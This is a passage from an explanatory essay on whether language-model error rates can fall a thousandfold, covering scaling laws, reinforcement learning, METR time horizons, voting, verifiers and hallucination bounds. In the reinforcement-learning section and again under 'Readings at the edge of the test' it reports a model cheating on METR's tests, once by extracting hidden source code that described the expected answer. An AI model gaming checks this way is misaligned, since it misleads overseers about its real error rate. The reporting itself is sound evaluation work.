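The fitted curve is S-shaped in the logarithm of compute. In its simplest form, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by a fixed factor. If that factor were ten, going from 90% to 99.99% correct would take about 1,100 times the compute, compared with 10^18 times for a thousandfold cut in reducible loss. This is about the most encouraging calculation for the hopeful side, but it assumes that accuracy keeps rising toward 100%. The full formula includes a ceiling that can be lower. With a ceiling of 99%,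 the error rate would never fall below 1%. Researchers cannot locate the ceiling from models that solve only a quarter of the problems.

### Training on getting the task right

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at a task rather than for predicting what a person wrote. The model writes perhaps 64 solutions to a problem with a checkable answer, and a program grades them. Training then makes the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the incorrect ones less likely.

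If a model makes 64 attempts at each of 10,000 problems, using 5,000 tokens per attempt, it generates 3.2 billion tokens in one round. In the next round, a slightly better model makes new attempts. The supply of human text does not limit this process the way it limits pre-training, but three other things do.

Compute limits how much a model can learn from its own attempts, because every attempt uses some. The model also has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from success. If it solves a problem one time in ten, 64 attempts will almost certainly include a correct one. If it solves the problem one time in 10,000, there is a 99.4% chance that all 64 fail and the model learns nothing from them. The starting ability comes from pre-training, so human text still matters indirectly. A similar difficulty arises when the model is almost always right, because mistakes become rare. A model that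 is right 99.99% of the time fails about once in 10,000 attempts, and after each further tenfold cut in the error rate, it takes ten times as many attempts to find the same number of mistakes.

The third limit is the supply of tasks that a program can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new line of research. In November 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested models on some tasks of this kind. The models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring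 philosophical arguments.

A model trained this way learns to pass the check, which it can sometimes do without doing the task. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR does not attribute the cheating to reinforcement learning, and thinks the prompts in its tests also affect how often models cheat. But a flawed check in training would reward this behaviour, which would lower the measured error rate without lowering the real one.

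### Small gains per step and long tasks

The most influential argument against using the loss concerns long tasks. If a model has an independent probability p of making an error at each step and never corrects its errors, its chance of finishing n steps is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to one half at n = ln(1/2)/ln(1 − p), or about 0.69/p, which is 69 steps at a 1% error rate and about 69,000 at 0.001%. On a test of single steps, the same thousandfold improvement would raise accuracy from 99% to 99.999%, less than one percentage point.

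*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) is named after this effect. Suppose a model gets single steps right half the time. For the length of task it can complete half the time to keep doubling, its accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, then 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Each gain in accuracy is smaller than the last, but each doubles the length. The argument explains why removing errors is so valuable, but it does not make them easier to remove, because the error rate still has to fall by roughly half at every doubling.

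The experiment in the paper isolates one kind of mistake. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the accuracy of the best model tested without room to reason, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, fell below 50% within 15 turns. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that drop, which does not fit a nearly perfect first step.

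To find out why the models got worse as they went on, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the more errors the model made at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning. A model that learned to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled record with more errors. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but they were just as susceptible to self-conditioning.

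Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer did not become less accurate after earlier mistakes. Qwen3's reasoning versions kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Their input also left out their earlier reasoning, which may have stopped old mistakes from affecting later answers.

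The team then measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, six steps would imply an error rate of about 4% per step, and 2,176 steps about 0.01%. This roughly 350-fold reduction, on one kind of step, is among the closest things to a measured thousandfold gain.

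The step is very simple, though. A few lines of ordinary code would add the numbers without errors. Sinha and colleagues describe success on this task as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. Their scoring also stops at the first mistake, whereas a programmer can often notice a mistake and fix it.

### A half-life for AI agents

Real work does not divide into equal steps, so METR measures it in human time. It times skilled professionals on software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a success rate of one half. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that this horizon had doubled about every 207 days. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, made from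 METR's results up to April 2026, puts the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that the curve could be explained by a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. A model's success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon, T, would be its half-life. The chance of completing a task of length t would be 0.5^(t/T), so doubling the length would square the success rate. For example, a model with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

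The half-life alone then determines how long a task a model can complete at any given success rate. For 80% success the length is about a third of the half-life, for 90% a seventh, for 99% one sixty-ninth and for 99.9% about one seven-hundredth. Each additional nine of reliability divides the length by about ten. Ord calculated that if the length doubles every seven months, it takes about two years for models to add a nine on tasks of a given length. Adding three nines would take six years, or about three and a half at the faster rate since 2023.

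### The fall in errors since GPT-4

In METR's January 2026 table, GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested three years later, has a horizon of at least 16 hours. Under the half-life model, the chance of failure in a minute of task time fell from 18% to 0.07%. The underlying failure rate fell about 270-fold in three years, and another fourfold drop would bring the total to a thousandfold.

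Ord's formula assumes a constant failure rate, so a half-life of 16 hours implies an 80% horizon of just over 5 hours, but METR's chart shows 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Other models show a similar gap. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A constant failure rate would make them only three times shorter, so models fail on short tasks more often than the formula predicts.

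In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has a second parameter, k:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

With k = 1, the Weibull is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Values of k clustered around 0.6 for AI models, with little change from older models to newer ones, and the value for people was 0.37. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fitted slightly better still. The two curves agree closely in the middle, where most of the data lie, but differ at high reliability. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizons are a twentieth as long as those from METR's curve, and he calls such horizons deeply uncertain.

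To see what this does to the 270-fold figure, take the Weibull and log-logistic curves that pass through both of Mythos Preview's horizons, and assume that GPT-4's curve had the same shape:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Fall in errors on a fixed short task since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5 h 9 min | 14 min | 83 seconds | 270-fold |
| Log-logistic | 3 h 6 min | 4 min | 16 seconds | 115-fold |
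| Weibull, k = 0.69 | 3 h 6 min | 2 min | 4 seconds | 48-fold |

A model with a horizon of two working days may thus be 99.9% reliable only on tasks that take a person a few seconds to a minute and a half. The table's last column matters more for the thousandfold claim. A horizon 270 times longer means 270 times fewer errors on the same task only if the failure rate is constant. A thousandfold cut in errors would take a horizon about 22,000 times longer with the Weibull curve in the table, and about 3,600 times longer with the log-logistic. Headlines about growth in task length therefore overstate the reduction in errors.

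None of the figures for 99% reliability and above was measured. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at about the same rate as those at lower reliability, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate as each other.

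### Whether failures are random

The half-life model treats failure as a random event that could happen at any minute of a task. METR's repeated runs suggest that failure depends largely on the particular task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over 2 hours, succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each run were an independent coin toss, six runs of a task would all succeed less than 2% of the time. Most of GPT-5's failures at this length were on tasks where trying again did not help.

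Suppose each task has a constant failure rate, but the rate differs between tasks. Among long tasks, almost all the successes come from those with low failure rates, so the average success rate declines more slowly than it would with a single half-life. The curve then looks as if the failure rate falls during a task, even though it is constant. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. It may also explain the human curve, which combines people of different ability. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than a fifth of the time on tasks of 12 hours, where a single half-life would give 0.4%.

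Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that horizon curves of the usual shape can never rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. He then uses repeated runs to learn how the rate changes. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task of the same kind that is twice as long. If the rate falls during the task, succeeding twice is as likely as succeeding once at a task more than twice as long, and if it rises, less than twice as long.

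In METR's public data, Zhao found no model for which the factor was clearly above two. For the median frontier model, it was about 1.4 in the newer release and 1.3 in the older one. This suggests that the failure rate rises with length, but the evidence is fragile: when Zhao kept only the newer release's tasks for which METR had timed people directly, none of the ten frontier models was clearly below two. The method also assumes that difficulty is distributed the same way among short and long tasks, and Zhao cannot confirm this from the data. He discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, which he then checked.

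A rising failure rate could mean that mistakes compound, as they did in the running-total experiment. But the reasoning models in that experiment did not have this problem, and the frontier models METR tested also reason before they act. Zhao's other explanation is that tasks become harder for a model faster than they become longer for a person. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need to test models on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

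### Readings at the edge of the test

The 270-fold figure depends on a measurement that METR itself distrusts. Since May 2026, its chart has carried a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Estimates below 16 hours can also be uncertain. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

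The comparison also mixes a GPT-4 figure (3.5 minutes) from before METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026 with a Mythos Preview figure (16 hours) from after. The mistake had raised recent models' values by up to about a fifth. If the correction had lowered GPT-4's value by a fifth too, the ratio would be about 340 instead of 270. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the 16-hour figure.

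Horizon estimates can depend heavily on how doubtful runs are scored. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours under one treatment of its cheating and more than 270 hours under another, and METR accepts neither as a measure of its ability. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September on five demanding tasks, including a contest in AI research and a test of reasoning about concepts.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest evidence on public models in November. The new version of the chart adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The longer tasks should make the top of the 50% curve easier to locate, but they add no data on short tasks, where success rates such as 99.9% would show.

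Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial to support conclusions about ordinary jobs, and quotes METR's own list of differences: programs score every task, no other agents take part, resources are seldom scarce, and few tasks penalize a single mistake. The last difference matters most for error rates, because a model that breaks something, notices and repairs it scores the same as one that made no mistake. A model can therefore have a long horizon and still make many errors along the way. Because programs can score every task, METR's horizons also come mostly from the kind of work where reinforcement learning helps most.

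## The view that errors can be caught by checking

A system built around a model can be far more reliable than the model's individual answers. It can run the same question through the model several times and compare the answers, or test each answer and discard the ones that fail. Engineers deal with other unreliable parts this way. Bits in computer memory sometimes flip by accident, but error-correcting codes repair nearly all of them, so programmers can act as though memory never fails. If the same approach works for language models, a thousandfold cut in errors may not require a better model.

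### Voting

Suppose a model gets 1% of its answers wrong and its errors on separate attempts are independent. If the system takes the majority of three answers, it is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong. Each of the three possible pairs has a 0.01^2 chance of both being wrong, so the error rate is about 0.03%. With five answers, at least three have to be wrong. Each of the ten possible triples has a 0.01^3 chance of all being wrong, so the error rate is about 0.001%. Five answers therefore cut errors a thousandfold for five times the compute per question, whereas a thousandfold cut in the reducible loss takes about 10^18 times the training compute.

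A less accurate model needs more votes. At a 10% error rate, a thousandfold cut takes 13.

Now suppose that all the samples share one error in ten, so the model gets 0.1% of questions wrong on every attempt. Voting removes nearly all the other errors, but the error rate stays at 0.1% or above however many votes the system collects. The gain is at most tenfold. For a thousandfold gain, no more than one error in a thousand could be shared. The hopeful view depends on how many errors are shared, because extra votes take little compute but too few of the errors may be independent.

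A majority vote can preserve an error that a model makes on only some attempts. If the model gets a question wrong 60% of the time, the majority of 101 attempts is wrong about 98% of the time, but if it gets the question wrong 40% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as voters are added, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that some shared cause has pushed each voter's accuracy below one half. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) represents the shared cause as a hidden state that changes the error rates of all nine voters at once.

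### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known success of voting, an experiment with the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. When earlier researchers asked leading models to write out whole solutions, the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

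Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to the model for each move. Each call included the positions of the disks, the previous move and a strategy: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise make the only legal move that does not involve it. The model replied with its move and the resulting positions, which the system passed to the next call. No call included any moves before the previous one, so a long history could not interfere with the model's choice of move.

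For each move, the system kept collecting answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same, the right one wins with probability

p^3/(p^3 + (1 − p)^3)

The model made an error on roughly one in a thousand moves, so without voting it would make about a thousand mistakes in a million moves. Voting lowers the error rate to about one in a billion, which leaves about a 0.1% chance of any mistake in a million moves. The system used voting and solved the puzzle without an error.

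The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. Larger reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more for no benefit. The system called the model at least three times per move, or more than three million times in all. The expected cost of a task with s steps grows as s·ln(s). At the same error rate, a task of a billion steps would need a lead of four votes instead of three.

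All this depends on errors being independent, and in the experiment some were correlated. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly a tenth of the time, and errors tended to fall on the same steps. When the researchers tried to repair badly formatted answers and allowed long ones, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than would be expected if errors were independent. They therefore discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, which removed many of these shared errors.

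One step still took 18 votes. In the sample answers Meyerson and colleagues published for that step, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it treated disk 14 as the top disk instead of disk 2. Two of the wrong answers proposed the same illegal move but described the resulting positions differently, so the system counted them as different answers. If the model had described the positions the same way each time, the wrong votes would have counted toward the same answer.

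The puzzle is also a favourable case because the prompt contained a rule that determined every move, each step had exactly one right answer, and a short ordinary program could have solved it. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from coming up with one, and the puzzle tested only the first. In a smaller experiment, the system had to work out for itself how to break a multiplication into steps. With enough votes, it solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. A lawyer's brief or a research plan has no obvious division into small steps, and votes are hard to count because two good versions of a step rarely match word for word.

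### How often models make the same mistake

GPT-4.1 mini had learned the rule but sometimes misapplied it. A model that has learned something false will instead repeat it on every attempt. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a program was correct or whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. They estimated how closely the judgements behind the votes were correlated, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. For repeated answers from one model, the median correlation was 1.00, and taking the majority of three such answers gained almost nothing.

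Different models should do better, since they come from different companies and training runs. For pairs of freely downloadable models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6. Li and Hai give a formula for the error that remains however many such models vote:

lowest error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

Here p is the accuracy of one model, ρ is the correlation, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below the point z standard deviations above the mean. The table shows the formula's results at a correlation of 0.6 and the highest correlation at which voting could cut errors a thousandfold.

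| Error rate of one model | Lowest error rate by voting | Reduction | Highest correlation for a thousandfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 1.4 times | 0.06 |
| 10% | 4.9% | 2 times | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.13% | 7.5 times | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 0.003% | 30 times | 0.42 |

Under the formula, voting becomes more useful as models improve, provided the correlation stays the same. The last two rows are rough because the formula also assumes that a bell curve describes very rare errors, which nobody has tested.

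Models' errors probably become more correlated as the models become more accurate. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

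Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in much newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better, for 400 pairs where the right choice was known. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been wrong on about 1.8% of pairs. It was wrong on 6.7%, compared with an average of about 8% for a single model. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On a second set of questions, about safety, the vote was less accurate than the average model.

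Weaker models made more independent errors, and the errors of small downloadable models were almost uncorrelated with those of the leading models. But because the small models were often wrong, adding five of them to a vote among six leading ones raised accuracy only from 90% to 91.5%, still less than the 93.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached by themselves.

A majority vote among models on a legal question can reject a correct answer that one of them gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and on average 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. The majority's answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

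Results are better when wrong answers can differ. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) used one model, Qwen3-235B, to generate 12 solutions to each of 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest. A vote among the 12 gave the right answer to 11 problems. Liu then had four different models solve each problem once, and chose from the 12 the solution that agreed with most of them. This gave the right answer to 17 problems, the most possible, because only 17 had a right answer among their 12 solutions. A wrong calculation can produce almost any number, so models that make mistakes independently rarely reach the same wrong answer.

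On 500 other competition problems, the same method raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.6%, so errors fell by less than a third. Liu also measured how often all four models gave the same wrong answer, since comparing answers cannot detect such an error. This happened on 0.4% of those problems, 3% of a set of graduate science questions and 14% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. To cut a 4.8% error rate a thousandfold, that rate would have to be about 0.005%, some 80 times lower than the 0.4% Liu found on the competition problems.

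Some of these shared errors are mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, that all 37 models got wrong. In some cases where nearly all the models chose the same option and the test marked it wrong, the test was at fault. So the true correlation between models' errors may be somewhat lower than the measured one, but researchers cannot tell by how much without checking the questions by hand.

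### Ten thousand attempts at a problem

Voting wastes an attempt that is right but in the minority. If a system could recognise a correct answer when it saw one, a single success among thousands of failures would be enough. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured how this changes the return on training compute. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. A problem counted as solved if any one of k attempts was right. They fitted the share solved with this formula, where C is the training compute:

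−log(share solved) = E + A/C^α

E and A are constants, and all three fitted values depend on k. When nearly every problem is solved, the left side is close to the share of problems that remain unsolved, so the error rate can't fall much below E.

On GSM8K, the exponent α rose from 0.12 with one attempt per problem to 0.38 with 10,000, and the floor vanished after about 100 attempts. At an exponent of 0.38, a thousandfold cut in the unsolved share would take about 10^8 times the training compute, compared with 10^18 times for the reducible loss. On MATH, the exponent at 10,000 attempts was 0.58, but the floor stayed at about 0.45, so models would solve at most e^(−0.45), or 64%, of the problems, however much compute goes into training.

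Neither figure is very reliable beyond Pythia. With 10,000 attempts, the fits predicted the largest model's results reliably only from models that had used at least about a thirtieth of its compute, so extending them over eight orders of magnitude is a guess. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a newer model that is smaller than the largest Pythia, can solve 98% of a set of 128 MATH problems at least once if it makes enough attempts, so the floor on MATH isn't a limit set by the problems.

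That 98% comes from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), which also reports that a majority vote over the same attempts gives the right answer to only about 43% of the problems. For about another 55%, the model produced a correct solution but the vote did not select it.

Extra attempts also help less than the average success rate would imply. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Switching to a second model, Gemma-7B, doesn't help much, because it mostly fails on the same problems.

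Scores of this kind assume that someone can pick out the correct attempt. Benchmarks come with an answer key, but a user who needs the model to find the answer doesn't have one.

### Proof checkers

Mathematics has a nearly perfect way to choose among a model's attempts. A formal proof is written in a precise language that a computer can read, so a program called a proof checker can test whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, call such a checker an oracle verifier, because it never accepts a wrong proof. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a valid proof on each attempt has a 99.9% chance of finding one within about 7,000 attempts. If they all fail, the user gets no proof rather than a false one.

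With a proof checker, the rate of wrong answers can fall by far more than a thousandfold even if the model is no more reliable than before. It also no longer matters whether models tend to make the same errors, because the checker rejects a wrong proof no matter how many models agree on it.

The guarantee covers only what the checker examines. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) points out that a proof is sound relative to a formal statement and a trusted implementation of the checker, but does not show that the statement is the right one. For example, a proof checker will accept a proof that a program returning an empty list satisfies the requirement "the output is in ascending order", although the person who asked for a sorting program also wanted the output to contain the original items. Someone has to translate the request into formal language, and the checker will not catch mistakes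 in that translation. Most requests, such as summarising a report or advising a patient, have no formal statement.

### Checks that sometimes accept wrong answers

Software tests, other models and human reviewers are imperfect verifiers. They reject some right answers, which only means the model has to try again, but they also accept some wrong ones, and those errors remain. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the verifier accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 900 right ones and 10 wrong ones, so about 1.1% of the accepted answers are wrong. This check cuts the error rate about ninefold, and more attempts would not lower it further, because each new batch contains the same mix of right and wrong answers. To cut the error rate a thousandfold, from 10% to 0.01%, the verifier would have to accept fewer than one in a thousand of the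 wrong answers.

The same verifier does much worse on hard problems, where people are most tempted to let the model try repeatedly. If the model is right only 10% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers the verifier accepts 100 right ones and 90 wrong ones, so nearly half of what it accepts is wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this with programming exercises. They had models write programs until one passed a standard set of tests, then ran a much larger set to check whether that program was correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first set and failed the second. For many of them, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model. When the researchers counted faulty programs as a harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero.

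A wrong answer that passes one check tends to pass the next, so adding checks removes fewer errors than it would if the checks failed independently. Three independent checks that each let through a tenth of wrong answers would together let through only one in a thousand. Iyengar examined eight language models' verdicts on wrong answers to competition problems, and a third of those answers passed at least six of the eight models. Requiring a majority of checkers to approve can make accepted answers less reliable, if the majority lets in proportionally more wrong answers than right ones. This happened on the competition problems but not on a set of science questions.

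Models are especially poor at checking their own work. In tests with medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the model's original answer was wrong than when it was right. The model mostly approved its original answers, so it seemed to check well only when those answers were right. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) uses the term "blind spot" for the errors that survive a chain of checks because the model is prone to make them and its verifier is prone to miss them. It cites evidence that the blind spot grows as the models producing the answers get stronger, because their mistakes are harder to see.

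Running a program, looking up a citation or measuring a physical object can expose an error that every language model shares. Such checks are therefore more useful than asking another language model.

### Software that is easy to test

Checking has brought the largest practical gains in programming, where a model can run its own code and see what fails. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, and possibly more than 100 times longer. The author had expected it to be about four times longer. The estimate put the horizon for these tasks at between a month and several years of human work in March 2026.

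On these tasks, the model first writes a large set of tests, then repeatedly revises its program to pass more of them. A mistake in one round shows up as a failed test in the next, so it rarely ruins the project. The usual arithmetic for long tasks, which treats a single uncorrected error at any step as fatal, therefore doesn't apply. Because these tasks are easy to check, developers can also train models on them with reinforcement learning, and the models can then check themselves while working.

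The figures are one researcher's estimates, based partly on his own projects and partly on results he had seen elsewhere. He had models work on two programs that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of labour, and judged that the models completed 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work. One of the programs seemed to have beaten, or nearly beaten, a large closed-source program in some respects, but it fell short of it in others. It also had bugs, missing features and low-quality code. The tests had not covered everything he cared about.

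The estimate also concerns a 50% success rate. Redwood Research puts the 90% horizon on the same tasks much lower. It forecast that at the end of 2026 the 90% horizon would be hours or days, while the 50% horizon would be years or decades. It also estimates that horizons are two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work than on METR's tasks. Repeated testing has let models attempt much longer projects, but a one in ten failure rate on projects that take a few days is far from a thousandfold reduction in errors.

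## The view that some errors cannot be removed

Voting and checking help only if the model can produce a right answer and there is a way to identify it. Some researchers argue that no model can meet this condition on every task. The prompt may not determine the answer, the training text may not contain the necessary fact, or no program may be able to solve the problem. If such cases make up more than a thousandth of today's errors, a model that always answers cannot make a thousand times fewer errors.

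### Prompts that leave the answer open

A prompt often leaves out something the answer depends on. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, measures how much. He treats the prompt X and the wanted answer Y as random, and defines a task's reliability ceiling as

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of the answer, the number of bits of uncertainty about it before anyone reads the prompt. I(X;Y) is the mutual information, the number of those bits that the prompt removes.

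Suppose a manager asks an assistant to book a table. The manager has eight favourite restaurants, two for each of four cuisines, and is equally likely to want any of them, so H(Y) is 3 bits. The manager names only the cuisine, which leaves two possible restaurants. This removes 2 of the 3 bits, so R* is 2/3. By the data processing inequality, the model's reply cannot contain more information about the right restaurant than the prompt did, whatever the model's size or design.

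Majumdar divides the gap between R* and 1 into two parts. The resolvable part comes from missing information that someone could give the model. If the manager's calendar shows which restaurant it should be, adding the calendar to the prompt raises R* to 1. The subjective part comes from taste or judgement that has no fixed value, so no added context removes it. Formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified code have no gap. Factual questions and medical diagnosis have only a resolvable gap, while creative writing and open-ended advice have a subjective one.

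The ceiling differs from an error rate. When R* is 2/3, for example, the assistant's best guess is still wrong half the time. The ceiling can also be low when the assistant has made no error. A request for a poem determines little of the exact text a particular poet would write, but the reader may be happy with thousands of other poems. Majumdar allows for this in code by counting all programs that pass the same tests as one answer. Counting all poems that satisfy the reader as one answer would raise the ceiling for poetry too.

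To get from the ceiling to a failure rate, Majumdar proves that

failure rate ≥ (H(Y) − log(2M))/(L log V) − R*

where L is the length of the answer in tokens, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and M is the largest number of target answers that a single reply could acceptably match. This rarely gives a useful number. By the Chinchilla formula, text has an irreducible loss of 1.69 nats, or 2.4 bits, per token, whereas a token from a vocabulary of 32,000 could carry 15 bits. The first term is then at most about 0.16, so the formula implies some failures only if the prompt settles less than 16% of the answer.

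The proof also assumes that the model's only information about the answer comes from the prompt. But a trained model can answer "What is the capital of France?" because the answer was in its training text. For factual questions, the ceiling therefore matters only for facts that are in neither the prompt nor the training text. A model can also reply with a clarifying question, such as which of two restaurants the manager means. The permanent part of the gap then consists of questions where even the person asking has no settled idea of the right answer, and it is doubtful that a reply to such a question should count as an error.

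Majumdar finds some support for the ceiling in published test scores. On most writing tests, the five best models score about the same, well below the maximum, which suggests that they have reached a limit. On mathematics tests where the best models score about the same, their scores are nearly perfect. But similar scores may also mean that the models share a weakness or that the test's answer key is wrong.

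### Mistakes that build up as a model writes

Majumdar argues that models fall further below the ceiling because they write one token at a time, and the risk of error accumulates as it does over the steps of a long task. If each token has a probability of at least ε of making the answer unacceptable, an answer of L tokens has a probability of at most e^(−εL) of being acceptable. With ε at 0.1%, this limit is about 0.005% for a 10,000-token answer. The chance of an acceptable answer is lower still if early mistakes make later ones more likely.

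How far a mistake spreads depends on the task. In a program, many tokens depend mainly on nearby ones, as when an opening bracket needs a closing one, so a checker can often correct a mistake before the model continues. In a poem, a word has to suit the rhyme, tone and theme of the whole, so a checker cannot judge it until the poem is finished.

This decay depends on ε staying above zero for every model, so it does not set a minimum error rate. On a task with a ceiling of 1, better training can keep lowering ε. If ε is one in a million, the limit on accuracy for a 10,000-token answer is 99%. The proof also holds only if later tokens never undo an earlier error, but reasoning models can correct themselves before they answer.

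### Facts that the training text does not contain

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a minimum hallucination rate that depends on the training text. They use "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood that a model generates, and consider arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday. Because these facts follow no rule, a model can state one reliably only if it appeared in the training text.

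Suppose a training set contains ten statements about birthdays. Five give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two are each about a person no other statement mentions. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining nine do not mention the person it was about. So we can expect about 20% of further statements like these to be about people missing from the training set. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the share of cases seen exactly once to predict how often new ones will appear. The training set contains no evidence about a new person's birthday, so the model's guess will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

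The model may know the two birthdays it read once perfectly well. They matter because they indicate how many birthdays it has never read.

In 2025, Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues at OpenAI extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − δ

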